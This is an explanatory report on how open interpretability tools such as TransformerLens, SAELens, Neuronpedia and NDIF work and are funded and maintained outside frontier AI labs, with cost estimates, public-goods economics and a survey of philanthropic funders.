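# How Open Interpretability Infrastructure Is Funded and Governed Outside Frontier AI Labs

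## What open interpretability infrastructure consists of and who runs it

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model computes its outputs, by examining and altering its internal states. A language model such as Meta's Llama turns text into long lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and produces a probability for every possible next word. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, which the model then uses to compute a new set of internal values, called activations, for each input. Users of commercial services such as ChatGPT and Claude can't see the parameters or the activations, so researchers outside the companies work mostly on open-weight models, whose parameters they can download, run and inspect.

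Open interpretability infrastructure consists of shared code, published components that took a lot of computing power to train, websites for browsing what others have found, and pooled computers big enough for the largest models. Small teams at universities and nonprofits maintain much of it. Frontier labs, the companies that build the strongest models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also contribute as donors, makers of components and, above all, suppliers of models.

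### One experiment, step by step

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that fits in a dozen lines of code. It starts with Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta distributes through Hugging Face, a company whose website is the usual place to publish open models. Meta decides who may download the model.

The researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and records its activations. Ordinary software for running models doesn't normally save them, so this step needs a special library. In TransformerLens, one command returns both the model's output and the activations that produced it. In NNsight, written by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher marks which values to save.

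The researcher then makes an intervention, a deliberate change to an activation while the model is running. The code sets three neurons (three entries in layer 16's list of activations) to 10 at the last position of the prompt. The later layers use the changed activations, and the model's most likely next word changes from "truth" to "lie".

Since nothing else changed, those three numbers can cause the reversal. The experiment doesn't show whether the model itself uses them to represent falsehood, because the researchers chose the value 10 and tried it here on a single prompt. Activation patching is a similar but more careful method that takes its values from the model. As *MURANO* (2026) describes it, the researcher takes an activation from a run on one input, inserts it at the same place in a run on another, and measures how the output changes.

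To learn what an activation stands for, researchers often turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features out of many. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it in two steps. An encoder takes an activation x, a list of n numbers, and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

a list of M feature strengths, with M much larger than n. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. The W's and b's are the SAE's own parameters, and σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. In its basic form, training minimizes

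‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀,

the squared error of the copy plus a charge λ for each feature that is not zero. Researchers can then look at the texts that switch a feature on and give it a label such as "legal language", a job they now mostly hand to another language model. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, one published SAE turns 2,304 numbers into about 16,000 features, nearly all of them zero on any given word.

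Researchers don't need to train an SAE from scratch for Llama 3.1 8B, because a team at Fudan University has published a suite of them, and the website Neuronpedia displays their features. A researcher without a suitable graphics processor (GPU) can add the setting "remote=True" to run the intervention on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service at Northeastern University in Boston.

### The four layers

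Nearly every experiment uses code libraries. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022, and NNsight both read and change activations, and SAELens trains and loads SAEs. Until April 2026, TransformerLens rebuilt each family of models inside its own code so that one analysis script worked on all of them. As Dumas (2025) pointed out in *nnterp*, this required manual adaptation for every new architecture and introduced small numerical mismatches with the original. NNsight runs the original code unchanged, but the names of the internal parts then differ from model to model, so Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin wrapper around NNsight, to standardize them. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announced a version that, like NNsight, keeps the original model code, and that puts a uniform interface around it.

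Speed gives researchers little reason to choose one library over another. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on Llama 3.1 8B in four libraries, and each took about a third of a second. A researcher could switch libraries by rewriting scripts. Switching is harder for tools built on these libraries. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding the parts of a model that carry out a given task, loads its models through TransformerLens, so it can only search models that TransformerLens can load.

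The second layer consists of trained artifacts, which are published after costly training. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues at Google trained SAEs and related networks on every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of these networks span several layers, and their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers. Few outside groups could pay to train the whole suite, but it is cheap to store once published. It becomes outdated when new models come out, because an SAE fits only the model it was trained for or a close variant. Google has since released Gemma 4, and the Gemma 4 SAEs in Neuronpedia's catalogue come from David Chanin, the main developer of SAELens.

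Hosted sites let people explore such artifacts without writing code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the site was for a time a role-playing game in which visitors wrote explanations of neurons. They wrote more than 10,000, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The site dropped the game in early 2024 to serve researchers directly. Visitors can now search more than 50 million features, see which texts activate each one, and steer a model by turning a feature up or down. Unlike a file of SAE weights, such a site needs servers and someone to monitor them.

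Shared inference services exist because the largest open models do not fit on the equipment most researchers have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite a 530-billion-parameter model that fills a terabyte of GPU memory. They found that 60.6% of the interpretability papers they surveyed from February 2023 onward studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Small models have improved a great deal since that survey, but the hardware problem remains. NDIF keeps large models loaded and lets many users experiment on the same copy. Its models include Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, according to NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box*.

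| Layer | Example | Keeper | Main source of support | License |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code library | TransformerLens | Jonah Larson, with Bryce Meyer | Philanthropic grants (latest known: 2025) | MIT |
| Code library | NNsight | NDIF team, Northeastern University | US National Science Foundation (NSF) | MIT |
| Code library | SAELens | Decode (lead developer David Chanin) | Philanthropic grants to Decode | MIT |
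| Trained artifact | Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind | Google | CC-BY-4.0 |
| Hosted site | Neuronpedia | Decode (founder Johnny Lin) | Philanthropic grants, with some support from Anthropic | MIT, for code and data |
| Shared inference service | NDIF | Northeastern University | NSF | MIT, for the server code |

The MIT license lets anyone copy, change and resell the material, and CC-BY-4.0 also requires credit and a note of any changes. Users may therefore legally continue any of the six without its maintainer, but the licenses don't give them the machines that run Neuronpedia and NDIF or the time of the people who fix the code.

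The layers also depend on one another. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* page on Hugging Face names SAELens as the library for loading the suite. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reported that Neuronpedia was running several of its models on NNsight in January 2026. By August, Neuronpedia had its own engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) gives speed as one of the main reasons for building it, and reports that on one large DeepSeek model the engine processes text over 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard library.

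### Why outsiders want tools of their own

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team, where he had used Garcon, an in-house tool for examining large models. In the project's notes, he recalls becoming "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling" after he left. He borrowed much of Garcon's interface for TransformerLens.

Outsiders can use such tools to check what companies publish. Connor Kissane used TransformerLens to replicate part of an Anthropic paper on induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In May 2026 Anthropic released natural language autoencoders, pairs of models that translate activations into English and back again. Andy Xu, an outside contributor, trained a pair for a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Neuronpedia found that it worked surprisingly well on simple concepts but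 could not reproduce more complex results, such as a model planning the lines of a poem. The model's small size, rather than the method, may explain this. Outsiders can run such checks only on open models, so they largely cannot verify what a company reports about its own closed model.

Teaching depends on the same software. The interpretability exercises of ARENA, a training course in AI safety, use TransformerLens, and NDIF runs workshops with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. Some of the benefit goes to the labs. Callum McDougall, who wrote the ARENA exercises, later led the work on Gemma Scope 2 at Google, where Nanda now also works.

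Open tools also let outsiders pursue questions that companies have dropped. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", and the technical paper says its authors are less excited about new SAE designs. SAELens has continued to add them. Google may be right that the returns are falling, but McDougall and colleagues themselves say the field has no agreed measure of how good an SAE is.

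### What "outside frontier labs" means

A project can depend on AI companies for money, computing power or models. Projects often depend on them for some of these but not others, so calling a project "independent" means little without specifying in which respect.

NDIF has an NSF grant and uses machines at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's supercomputing center, so its funding and computing are about as independent as a project's can be. But its models come from Meta, DeepSeek, OpenAI and other developers, and users can work only with those whose provider has granted access.

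Neuronpedia gets most of its money from philanthropy, though it also lists Anthropic as a supporter. It too relies on AI companies more for models than for money. Of the 40 models on its home page in late 2026, 18 come from Google, 12 from Alibaba, three each from OpenAI and Meta, and one from DeepSeek. The other three come from two nonprofits, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI.

TransformerLens needs little computing power of its own because the library runs on its users' machines. According to Nanda's notes, a small model in a free online notebook is enough for many open problems. The project still needs models and someone to pay its maintainer.

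Grants, donated computing power and open-weight models can also be lost at different speeds. A grant has an end date, and a donor can shut off computing power. An open-weight model is harder to withdraw because other people keep copies. If a company stopped publishing weights, outsiders could continue today's experiments but would not have the weights of its next generation of models.

Published SAE suites blur the categories further, since they in effect provide computing that somebody has already done. The natural language autoencoders on Neuronpedia are also hard to categorize. Anthropic trained them to read the activations of one model from Google and one from Meta, and Neuronpedia serves them to the public for free. The default limit is 120 requests per user per hour, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026).

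## What upkeep costs and why users do not cover it

Open tools have five main costs, which rise for different reasons: writing the first version, maintaining it, answering users' questions, running machines for hosted services, and the one-time computing needed to train an artifact before anyone can use it.

| Cost | With more users | With larger models | With new architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
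| First build | No change | Little change | Little change |
| Maintenance | Rises a little, through bug reports | Rises a little, through testing | Rises steeply |
| User support | Rises | Little change | Rises when the interface changes |
| Hosting | Rises with requests | Rises steeply | Rises a little |
| Training artifacts | No change | Rises steeply | Starts again for each new model |

The cost of maintaining a library depends mostly on what other people publish. When a company releases a model with a new internal design, the library may fail on it until a maintainer adapts the code, even if the number of users hasn't changed. The number of users has more effect on support and hosting costs. An extra TransformerLens user adds work for the project only when they file a bug report or ask for help, while an extra Neuronpedia user who steers a model occupies a GPU that somebody has to pay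 for.

Maintenance and support are mostly wages. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that made many small grants for AI safety work, decided what to pay people. Its managers commonly offered about 70% of what the person could earn in industry, without health insurance or other benefits, so a programmer who could earn $150,000 would get $105,000. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, thought self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more than employees because they cover their own insurance, payroll taxes and administration. One full-time maintainer therefore costs roughly $100,000 a year, or less if the person accepts a deeper cut.

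### The bill for a suite of SAEs

Google released its first Gemma Scope suite in 2024, partly so that outsiders would not have to pay to train their own. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to estimate the cost of that training. The main release has more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The full count exceeds 2,000 because the team published several versions of each SAE, which differ in how many features stay active. The team trained each SAE on activations from 4 to 16 billion tokens (words and word fragments). In all, the team used more than 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes (22.5 million gigabytes) of activations to disk.

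Google runs its own chips and disks, so any conversion to dollars has to assume market prices. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and a fifth of that is about 6.3 × 10²². Google DeepMind (2024) described the same total as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, 15% is about 6.5 × 10²², so the two descriptions agree.

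An Nvidia H100, a GPU that many companies rent out, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second at 40% of its peak. Google mostly used the TPU v3, an older chip with a peak of 1.23 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Lieberum and colleagues report utilization for only one training setup, in which the chips reached about half their peak.

| Item | Quantity | Assumed price | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
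| Gemma Scope, computing on H100s | 44,000 GPU-hours | $2.50 an hour | $110,000 |
| Gemma Scope, computing on TPU v3s | 280,000 chip-hours | $2 an hour | $560,000 |
| Gemma Scope, storage | 22,500 terabytes | $20 per terabyte per month | $450,000 a month |
| Gemma Scope 2, storage | 110,000 terabytes | $20 per terabyte per month | $2.2 million a month |

Storage is the larger problem for anyone who pays retail prices. At the prices assumed here, one pass of 8 billion tokens through Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 hours on an H100 and costs about $250, while storing the activations from a single place in a single layer costs about $2,200 a month. By contrast, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days cost at least ten times less than recomputing them once, and they expected this to hold in general. At retail prices, an outsider would probably recompute activations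 instead of storing them. Repeating the pass separately for each of 2,000 SAEs could still cost up to $500,000, so training many of them from the same pass would save money.

McDougall and colleagues report about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters for Gemma Scope 2. If computing grew in proportion to storage, the H100 estimate would rise to a little over $500,000, but that is a guess. Networks that span several layers add most of the difficulty. In a naive design, the work of training them grows as fast as their parameter count. The team used special code for sparse data to reduce this to roughly linear growth, but still trained networks spanning every layer only for the two smallest models, of 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the three larger models, the multi-layer networks cover four layers.

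Making a published suite easy to browse costs extra. Decode, the group behind Neuronpedia, asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors publicly fund projects, to produce 40 million "feature dashboards" for Gemma Scope. Each dashboard is a page that shows what activates one feature, with an AI-written explanation. At that volume, every tenth of a cent per page adds $40,000 to the total cost.

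### Why users pay too little

A code library is a public good. One researcher's use leaves no less for the others, and an open license prevents the maintainer from keeping out people who don't pay. Such a good is worth funding if its users together value it at no less than it costs:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ C,

where vᵢ is the most that user i would pay rather than lose the library for a year, and C is the yearly cost.

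Suppose, for illustration, that 500 people use a library, each values it at $400 a year, and upkeep costs $100,000 a year. Together they value the library at twice what it costs, so everyone would gain if each paid $200. But a user who pays nothing while the other 499 pay does better still, because the other payments cover all but $200 of the upkeep and the user keeps the full $400 of benefit.

The incentive to give is weak whether upkeep can be partly funded or is all or nothing. If the library improves steadily with funding, each dollar creates $2 of value spread over 500 people, so the donor gets back 0.4 cents. If upkeep is all or nothing, a $200 payment matters only when the total would otherwise fall just short. A selfish user would pay $200 to save $400 only if the chance of the payment making that difference were above one half. With 500 users, that chance is usually far lower.

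A compulsory fee would raise the money but exclude poorer users. If 250 well-funded researchers instead valued the library at $700 each and 250 students valued it at $100 each, the total value would still be $200,000. A $400 fee would raise $100,000 from the researchers, but the students would go without the library and lose $25,000 of value in total, even though serving them would cost almost nothing. The fee would not work under an MIT license anyway, because the first buyer may give copies to everyone else.

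Nobody knows how much users truly value the library, either. Users have reason to understate its value if they expect a bill, and to overstate it if they only have to write a letter of support. People also give for reasons other than self-interest, such as loyalty to a project or a belief that the research matters. Incentives change most if a single user or donor values the library at more than its whole cost, because that payer has reason to fund it alone and the rest can use it for free. Maintainers therefore tend to look for one large payer instead of 500 small ones.

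### Hosted computing can charge

A shared inference service is different because one user's job delays another's. If a server can finish 60 jobs an hour on average, and jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, queueing theory gives the average time from submission to result as 1/(60 − λ) hours, where λ is the number of jobs that arrive each hour. At 30 jobs an hour, the average is 2 minutes. At 54 it is 10 minutes, and one more job an hour raises it to 12. That extra job uses the machine for an average of one minute but adds a total of 108 minutes to the waits for the other 54 jobs.

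The operator can ration the service because it can see and refuse each request. Neuronpedia, for example, has an hourly limit on natural language autoencoder requests. Such a limit protects other users, but it applies equally to urgent and unimportant jobs and brings in no money. Charging for each job could favor urgent ones and bring in revenue. Eight H100s rented at $2.50 an hour each cost about $175,000 a year. If they handled 30 jobs an hour around the clock, charging 67 cents per job would cover the rental.

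A charge of this kind can't easily pay for the software as well. Anyone may run NDIF's server code under its MIT license, so if an operator raised its price to pay programmers, a competitor could run the same code on the same hardware and charge less. Fees would also keep out many of the students these services are meant for. Much of what a site like Neuronpedia offers doesn't use a GPU. Many people can read a finished feature page with hardly any effect on one another, so that part of the site is hard to charge for.

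### How TransformerLens has been kept going

The TransformerLens library has many users but nothing to sell. In 2025 Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, a supporter, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on it. He wrote on Manifund that their creators included Meta's research arm and the AI evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. If each repository's owner gave $200 a year, together they could employ a full-time maintainer, but none of them has to pay, and many of the repositories are probably student projects or abandoned experiments.

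TransformerLens took a lot of work to maintain under its first design because it rebuilt every family of models in its own code. According to the library's migration guide, somebody had to rewrite each new architecture's forward pass, the sequence of calculations from input to output. The shared code was also hard to read because it had to cover a range of subtly different models, according to *Getting Started*.

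This arrangement lasted through versions 1 and 2. When version 2.0 came out, the library covered roughly two dozen model families. Larson recalls that support for new models lagged behind the field while requests for particular models accumulated. The number of unsupported models grew with every AI company's release, regardless of the library's budget.

Bryce Meyer did most of this work after the library's creator, Neel Nanda, moved on. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Meyer $50,000 to build and improve open-source interpretability tools. In 2025 he asked donors on Manifund for $10,000 to cover two months of work on a new design, plus $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. His full goal was $30,000, which he expected would let him manage the library for the rest of the year.

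Nanda suggested that Meyer apply, and paid for the two months. He disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, added what he called a small donation. Callum McDougall said the library was invaluable to the ARENA course. Meyer later reported having funding for full-time development until the end of the year. Hundreds of projects depend on the library, and it got through the funding gap largely because Nanda, its creator, was willing to pay.

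Two months for $10,000 is $60,000 a year. If that was 70% of Meyer's potential industry salary, that salary would have been about $86,000, which is low for an experienced software engineer in the United States. At $60,000 a year, the estimated cost of Gemma Scope's computing on H100s would cover a maintainer's pay for nearly two years.

The money went into what became version 3.0, which Larson released in April 2026. This version needs only an adapter instead of a rewritten model. The adapter describes where the original code keeps its standard parts, such as the attention and normalization layers. The library attaches hooks to those parts, which let researchers read or change activations there. A new test suite compares the outputs with the original model's.

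Larson reports that TransformerLens 3.0 supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Meyer put the figure for version 2 at 200 models. The number of models rose about 45-fold while the number of architectures only about doubled, because one adapter serves every model with the same architecture. The number of architectures is therefore the better measure of upkeep. By June 2026 the project's README listed more than 50 architectures.

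The new design also created work for maintainers and users. The old way of loading models still runs alongside the new one, and Larson plans to remove it in the next major version. Old hook names still work through a translation layer, which he says has "a real maintenance cost". Version 2 adjusted a model's weights on loading to make them easier to analyze. Version 3 does this only if the user asks, so a researcher who misses the change may get different numbers from the same script. The new loader also came out without the old option to spread a model over several GPUs, which researchers need for large models.

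Meyer handed over the maintainer role before the release was finished. Larson, a software engineer with ten years' experience who had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, started contributing in fall 2025 and took over in February 2026. The only reason given in his announcement is that Meyer needed to "take a step back", so it is unclear whether the end of the funding played a part. The handover worked because Meyer happened to know someone with the skills and time to take over, and Larson had several months to learn the code first.

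The next maintainer can't apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported Meyer in 2023. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* announces that a new Transformative AI Fund has replaced it. EA Funds presents the new fund as a way to support early-stage projects, so a four-year-old library that needs another year of bug fixes is a poor match.

### What coding agents change

Writing an adapter suits an AI coding agent, a model that writes, runs and corrects programs by itself, because the task is narrow, the original model's code is public, and the result can be tested exactly. The model must produce the same outputs with the adapter as without it. With version 3.0, Larson announced a tool that would have Anthropic's Claude draft an adapter from an architecture's Hugging Face identifier, as a first step towards possibly automating the whole task.

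A later pull request, or batch of changes, added more than two dozen new adapters with Claude Fable 5 as co-author, according to a copy of the project's history on GitCode, a code-hosting site. The adapters cover model families from Baidu, IBM, LG, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, as well as some old translation models. In many cases their outputs matched the original models' exactly.

The same work uncovered faults that were already in the library. One had left parts of the new code permanently in training mode. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, could then stay active in ordinary use, so the same input could produce different results. The library also read a setting for how a model encodes word positions but never applied it. Researchers rely on the library to see what a model computes, so repairs like these may be worth more than another adapter.

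These results show that agents can now do much of what made TransformerLens expensive to maintain, but several other costs remain, including testing. For many large models in the batch, the adapter was tested only on a tiny stand-in with random weights. The notes on GitCode mark the real models as still needing verification on bigger hardware, including a family of MiniMax models with more than 100 billion parameters each. At 32-bit precision, 100 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory and rents for $20 an hour at the price assumed above. Checking one model is therefore cheap, but someone has to arrange the check, repeat it when the code changes, and judge the results.

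Reviewing adapters takes some care. One translation model from Meta scored only 38.6 on a text-quality check, while several other models scored close to 100. The adapter was sound, but the check had left out the marker that tells the model which language to write in. With the marker in place, the model translated correctly. The notes record this investigation and its answer, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust such an explanation before merging the code into a library that hundreds of projects use.

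Tests don't cover everything. According to TransformerLens' contributor guide, *Contributing*, the developers have set aside the acceptance tests for the old model-loading code because of a fault in the testing setup. Changes to that code's internals are therefore "essentially untested" at that level and need extra manual care. An agent can write such a change in minutes, but this saves less time if a person then has to check it line by line.

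Limited evidence from other scientific software points the same way. *pyOpenSci Funded to Tackle Thoughtful Adoption of AI Tools* (Wasser, 2026) reports on six months of discussions that pyOpenSci, which supports scientific software in Python, held at conferences and in its peer reviews. Many people found AI tools useful for specific, well-defined tasks, and most of those in its peer reviews used them daily. Maintainers also described strain and missed the human contact that used to make the work rewarding, which matters because volunteers work partly for enjoyment. The report relies on impressions from these discussions and does not include measurements of review time. pyOpenSci has a grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation to run a survey and focus groups.

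Cheaper maintenance doesn't give users more reason to pay for it. Suppose, again for illustration, that half of the library's $100,000 went to supporting new architectures and agents cut that half by 90%. Upkeep would fall to $55,000, which is much easier for one donor to cover. But a user who gave a dollar would still get back only about 0.7 cents of benefit, so the other 499 users would have as little reason to contribute as before. The savings also depend on a frontier lab's product. If Anthropic raised its prices or changed its terms, a project that relied on Claude would have to find another model or do the work by hand.

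Agents also make it easier to start new tools, and these need upkeep too. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) write in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that building an interpretability tool often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". They found the results hard to discover and poorly organized, so Neuronpedia started a directory of tools, papers and replications, which its editors must now fill in and keep current.

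## Philanthropic grants

Charitable donors pay for most of the work on TransformerLens, SAELens and Neuronpedia. Their money reaches maintainers in four main ways.

| Form | Who decides | Time to a decision | How long the money lasts | Does upkeep qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application to a large foundation | A staff grantmaker and one other person | 12 days and six weeks in two recent cases, longer in a queue | Varies by grant | Yes, but it competes with much larger projects |
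| Regranting | One person with a budget | Days | Often months | Yes, if that person values it |
| Pooled round | Several recommenders and the donor | Six to eight months, with an advance for most applicants | Until spent, then a new application | Yes, as general support |
| General support over several years | Foundation staff who know the recipient | Depends on the queue for renewals | Two to five years | Yes |

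### From application to payment

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The foundation recently approved $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after first speaking to the institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman.

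A maintainer can't count on a fast grant decision, because Coefficient Giving is limited more by staff than by money. In a May 2026 hiring post, it said a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. That is more than $120,000 a day over 250 working days. To keep up with that average, the grantmaker would have to investigate a $100,000 grant to a maintainer in less than a day.

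Scott Alexander, a blogger who has helped another fund choose its grants, doubted that staff time was the real obstacle. In the comments, he named five established organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million. Coefficient Giving replied that good organizations can be short of money because they want to diversify their funders and find other money scarcer, because some of their plans fall below Coefficient's bar for funding, or because they are waiting until a grantmaker has time for them.

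Regranting avoids this queue by giving individuals a budget to grant at their own discretion. At Manifund, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Manifund hoped to raise $5 million for 2026, enough for 15 proven regrantors with $200,000 each and 20 others with $50,000 each. Regrantors can decide within days, partly because they often already know the applicant.

*Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, a Manifund page, shows how regranting can fund software maintenance. A regrantor explains there that he asked David Chanin to apply and then funded the request in full. He admired the engineering of Decode, the group behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, but worried that it had lost its main researcher, and he thought Chanin could fill the gap. Few foundation officers would know that much about a small software team. However, a maintainer whom no regrantor knows may never get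 such an invitation.

Pooled rounds combine several people's judgments. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs them mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) describes the method. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing the value of an extra dollar at each level of funding. For example, the first $50,000 might keep a project open, while the next $50,000 pays for a less urgent hire. Tallinn draws his own curves to show how much he wants to defer to each recommender. Software uses both sets of curves to simulate many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn can then adjust the result.

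A Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) grant round takes six to eight months. SFF says most of its successful applicants get an advance, called a Speculation Grant, within a month of the advance being approved. Past recipients must apply again for each round, and the recommenders change, so a project funded in one round may be turned down in the next. A maintainer who relies on SFF for a whole year's budget would have to start the next application within months of receiving the last grant.

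Since 2025 SFF has also offered part of its money as matching pledges, which a recipient can collect only by raising money elsewhere. SFF wants the pledges to make recipients less dependent on any one donor. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $9.7 million in matching pledges out of $34.3 million recommended. Applicants who accepted the pledges got a boost in the evaluation. Matching pledges suit an organization with a fundraiser better than a library maintained by a single programmer.

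Multiyear grants usually go to organizations a foundation already knows. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab. When such a grant is general support, the recipient can pay for bug fixes without presenting each one as a new project. SFF's grants also count as general support, but SFF doesn't promise a second year.

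### How much the main funders give

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Its own figures for technical AI safety, security and field-building; 2026 is a projection |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | $350 million | 2025 from a staff member; 2026 is an estimate that doubles the first half of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $29 million for AI | $20–40 million for all causes | 2025 is an estimate from published recommendations; 2026 is its own estimate |
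| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | 2025 is an estimate; 2026 is its stated plan |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2025 is an announced program; 2026 is an estimate |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million | Estimates for the whole platform, including regranting |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Estimate for AI safety only |

The figure for SFF's AI share comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorts SFF's recommendations by subject. The rows overlap somewhat because funders also give through one another.

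Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the 2025 total and a little under 60% of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research center on philanthropy, that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025. That figure covers all of Coefficient's causes, including global health and farm animal welfare.

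Very little of this money is earmarked for interpretability tools, and even less for maintaining them. Most of it pays for research, policy work, training and computing power.

### A $160 million grant and the tools it relies on

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and aims to give rigorous research resources closer to those of a frontier lab. The grant provides a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the group needs. Resolution reports that confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation and that Coefficient is its only initial funder.

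Interpretability tools have received much smaller sums. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants for TransformerLens include $90,000 for a year of maintenance and major code changes, recorded in Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens* (2026). Neuronpedia's first grant was $2,500. Resolution has to pay for a large staff and a lot of computing, while a library may need only one or two people, so the difference doesn't prove that the tools are underfunded.

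Some of Resolution's money may reach the tools anyway. The base includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution plans to spend partly on outside alignment research and partly on "shared community infrastructure that we depend on". Resolution gives no figure for this budget, but if it were 1% of the base and half went to infrastructure, that half would be $540,000, enough to pay about five maintainers $100,000 each for a year. An organization of this size could be the one large funder that a library needs, though the library would then depend on an organization that has only one funder itself.

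Manifund cites Resolution as evidence for making small grants early. In 2023, Manifund's regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group that later merged with Resolution. Manifund calculates that if the grant had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than Manifund had regranted in total up to then.

The amount of money a group later raised is a poor measure of success for infrastructure, because a library that stays small and keeps working would look like a failure. Manifund also picked its examples to attract donors. Still, two of the grants it lists did help produce widely used tools. One went to Neuronpedia and the other to Joseph Bloom, who used it to release SAELens.

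### Neuronpedia's organization and finances

Lin built a working version of Neuronpedia before asking for money. In July 2023 Austin Chen of Manifund gave him $2,500 for work already done, which Chen thought would have cost $10,000 to $20,000 at market rates. Another funder approved $25,000. By February 9, 2024 Neuronpedia had no funding left, and Lin was paying for the site himself.

In his funding request on Manifund, Lin reported working more than 70 hours a week. He did all the programming and design, fixed bugs, answered requests and looked for grants. He asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year, which he considered close to the minimum, and said $500,000 would be better. The budget included about $90,000 for taxes, $5,000 to $7,000 a month for living costs, and $3,000 a month for contractors and other help. Servers, databases and similar costs came to $3,000 to $5,000 a month,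 at most a quarter of the total. The site then hosted only GPT-2 Small, which could run without a GPU, and Lin warned that larger models would quickly cost more.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave a grant later in 2024. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and SFF also gave money. SFF recommended $133,000 in general support for the group, then called Decode Research. That was about half of what Lin had requested to run the site alone, and by then Decode also included Bloom and Curt Tigges.

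Decode receives SFF's grants through its fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, a charity that holds and administers the money. SFF can fund only nonprofits that have charitable status or a sponsor with that status. Decode doesn't sell anything. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) says the site has "no method or plans for monetization" and carries no advertising. The public can donate through *Decode*, a page on the fundraising site Every.org, but the only donor it shows is Chanin, the group's own developer.

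The grant for Gemma Scope's feature dashboards was narrower. It paid only for computing, so Decode had to find the staff time elsewhere. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* records that Decode had already made about a fifth of the 40 million pages and had no other money set aside for the rest. Chen supported the grant but complained that the application gave little detail. Lin said he had left details out in case Google DeepMind didn't want them public, then added them because the project was public anyway.

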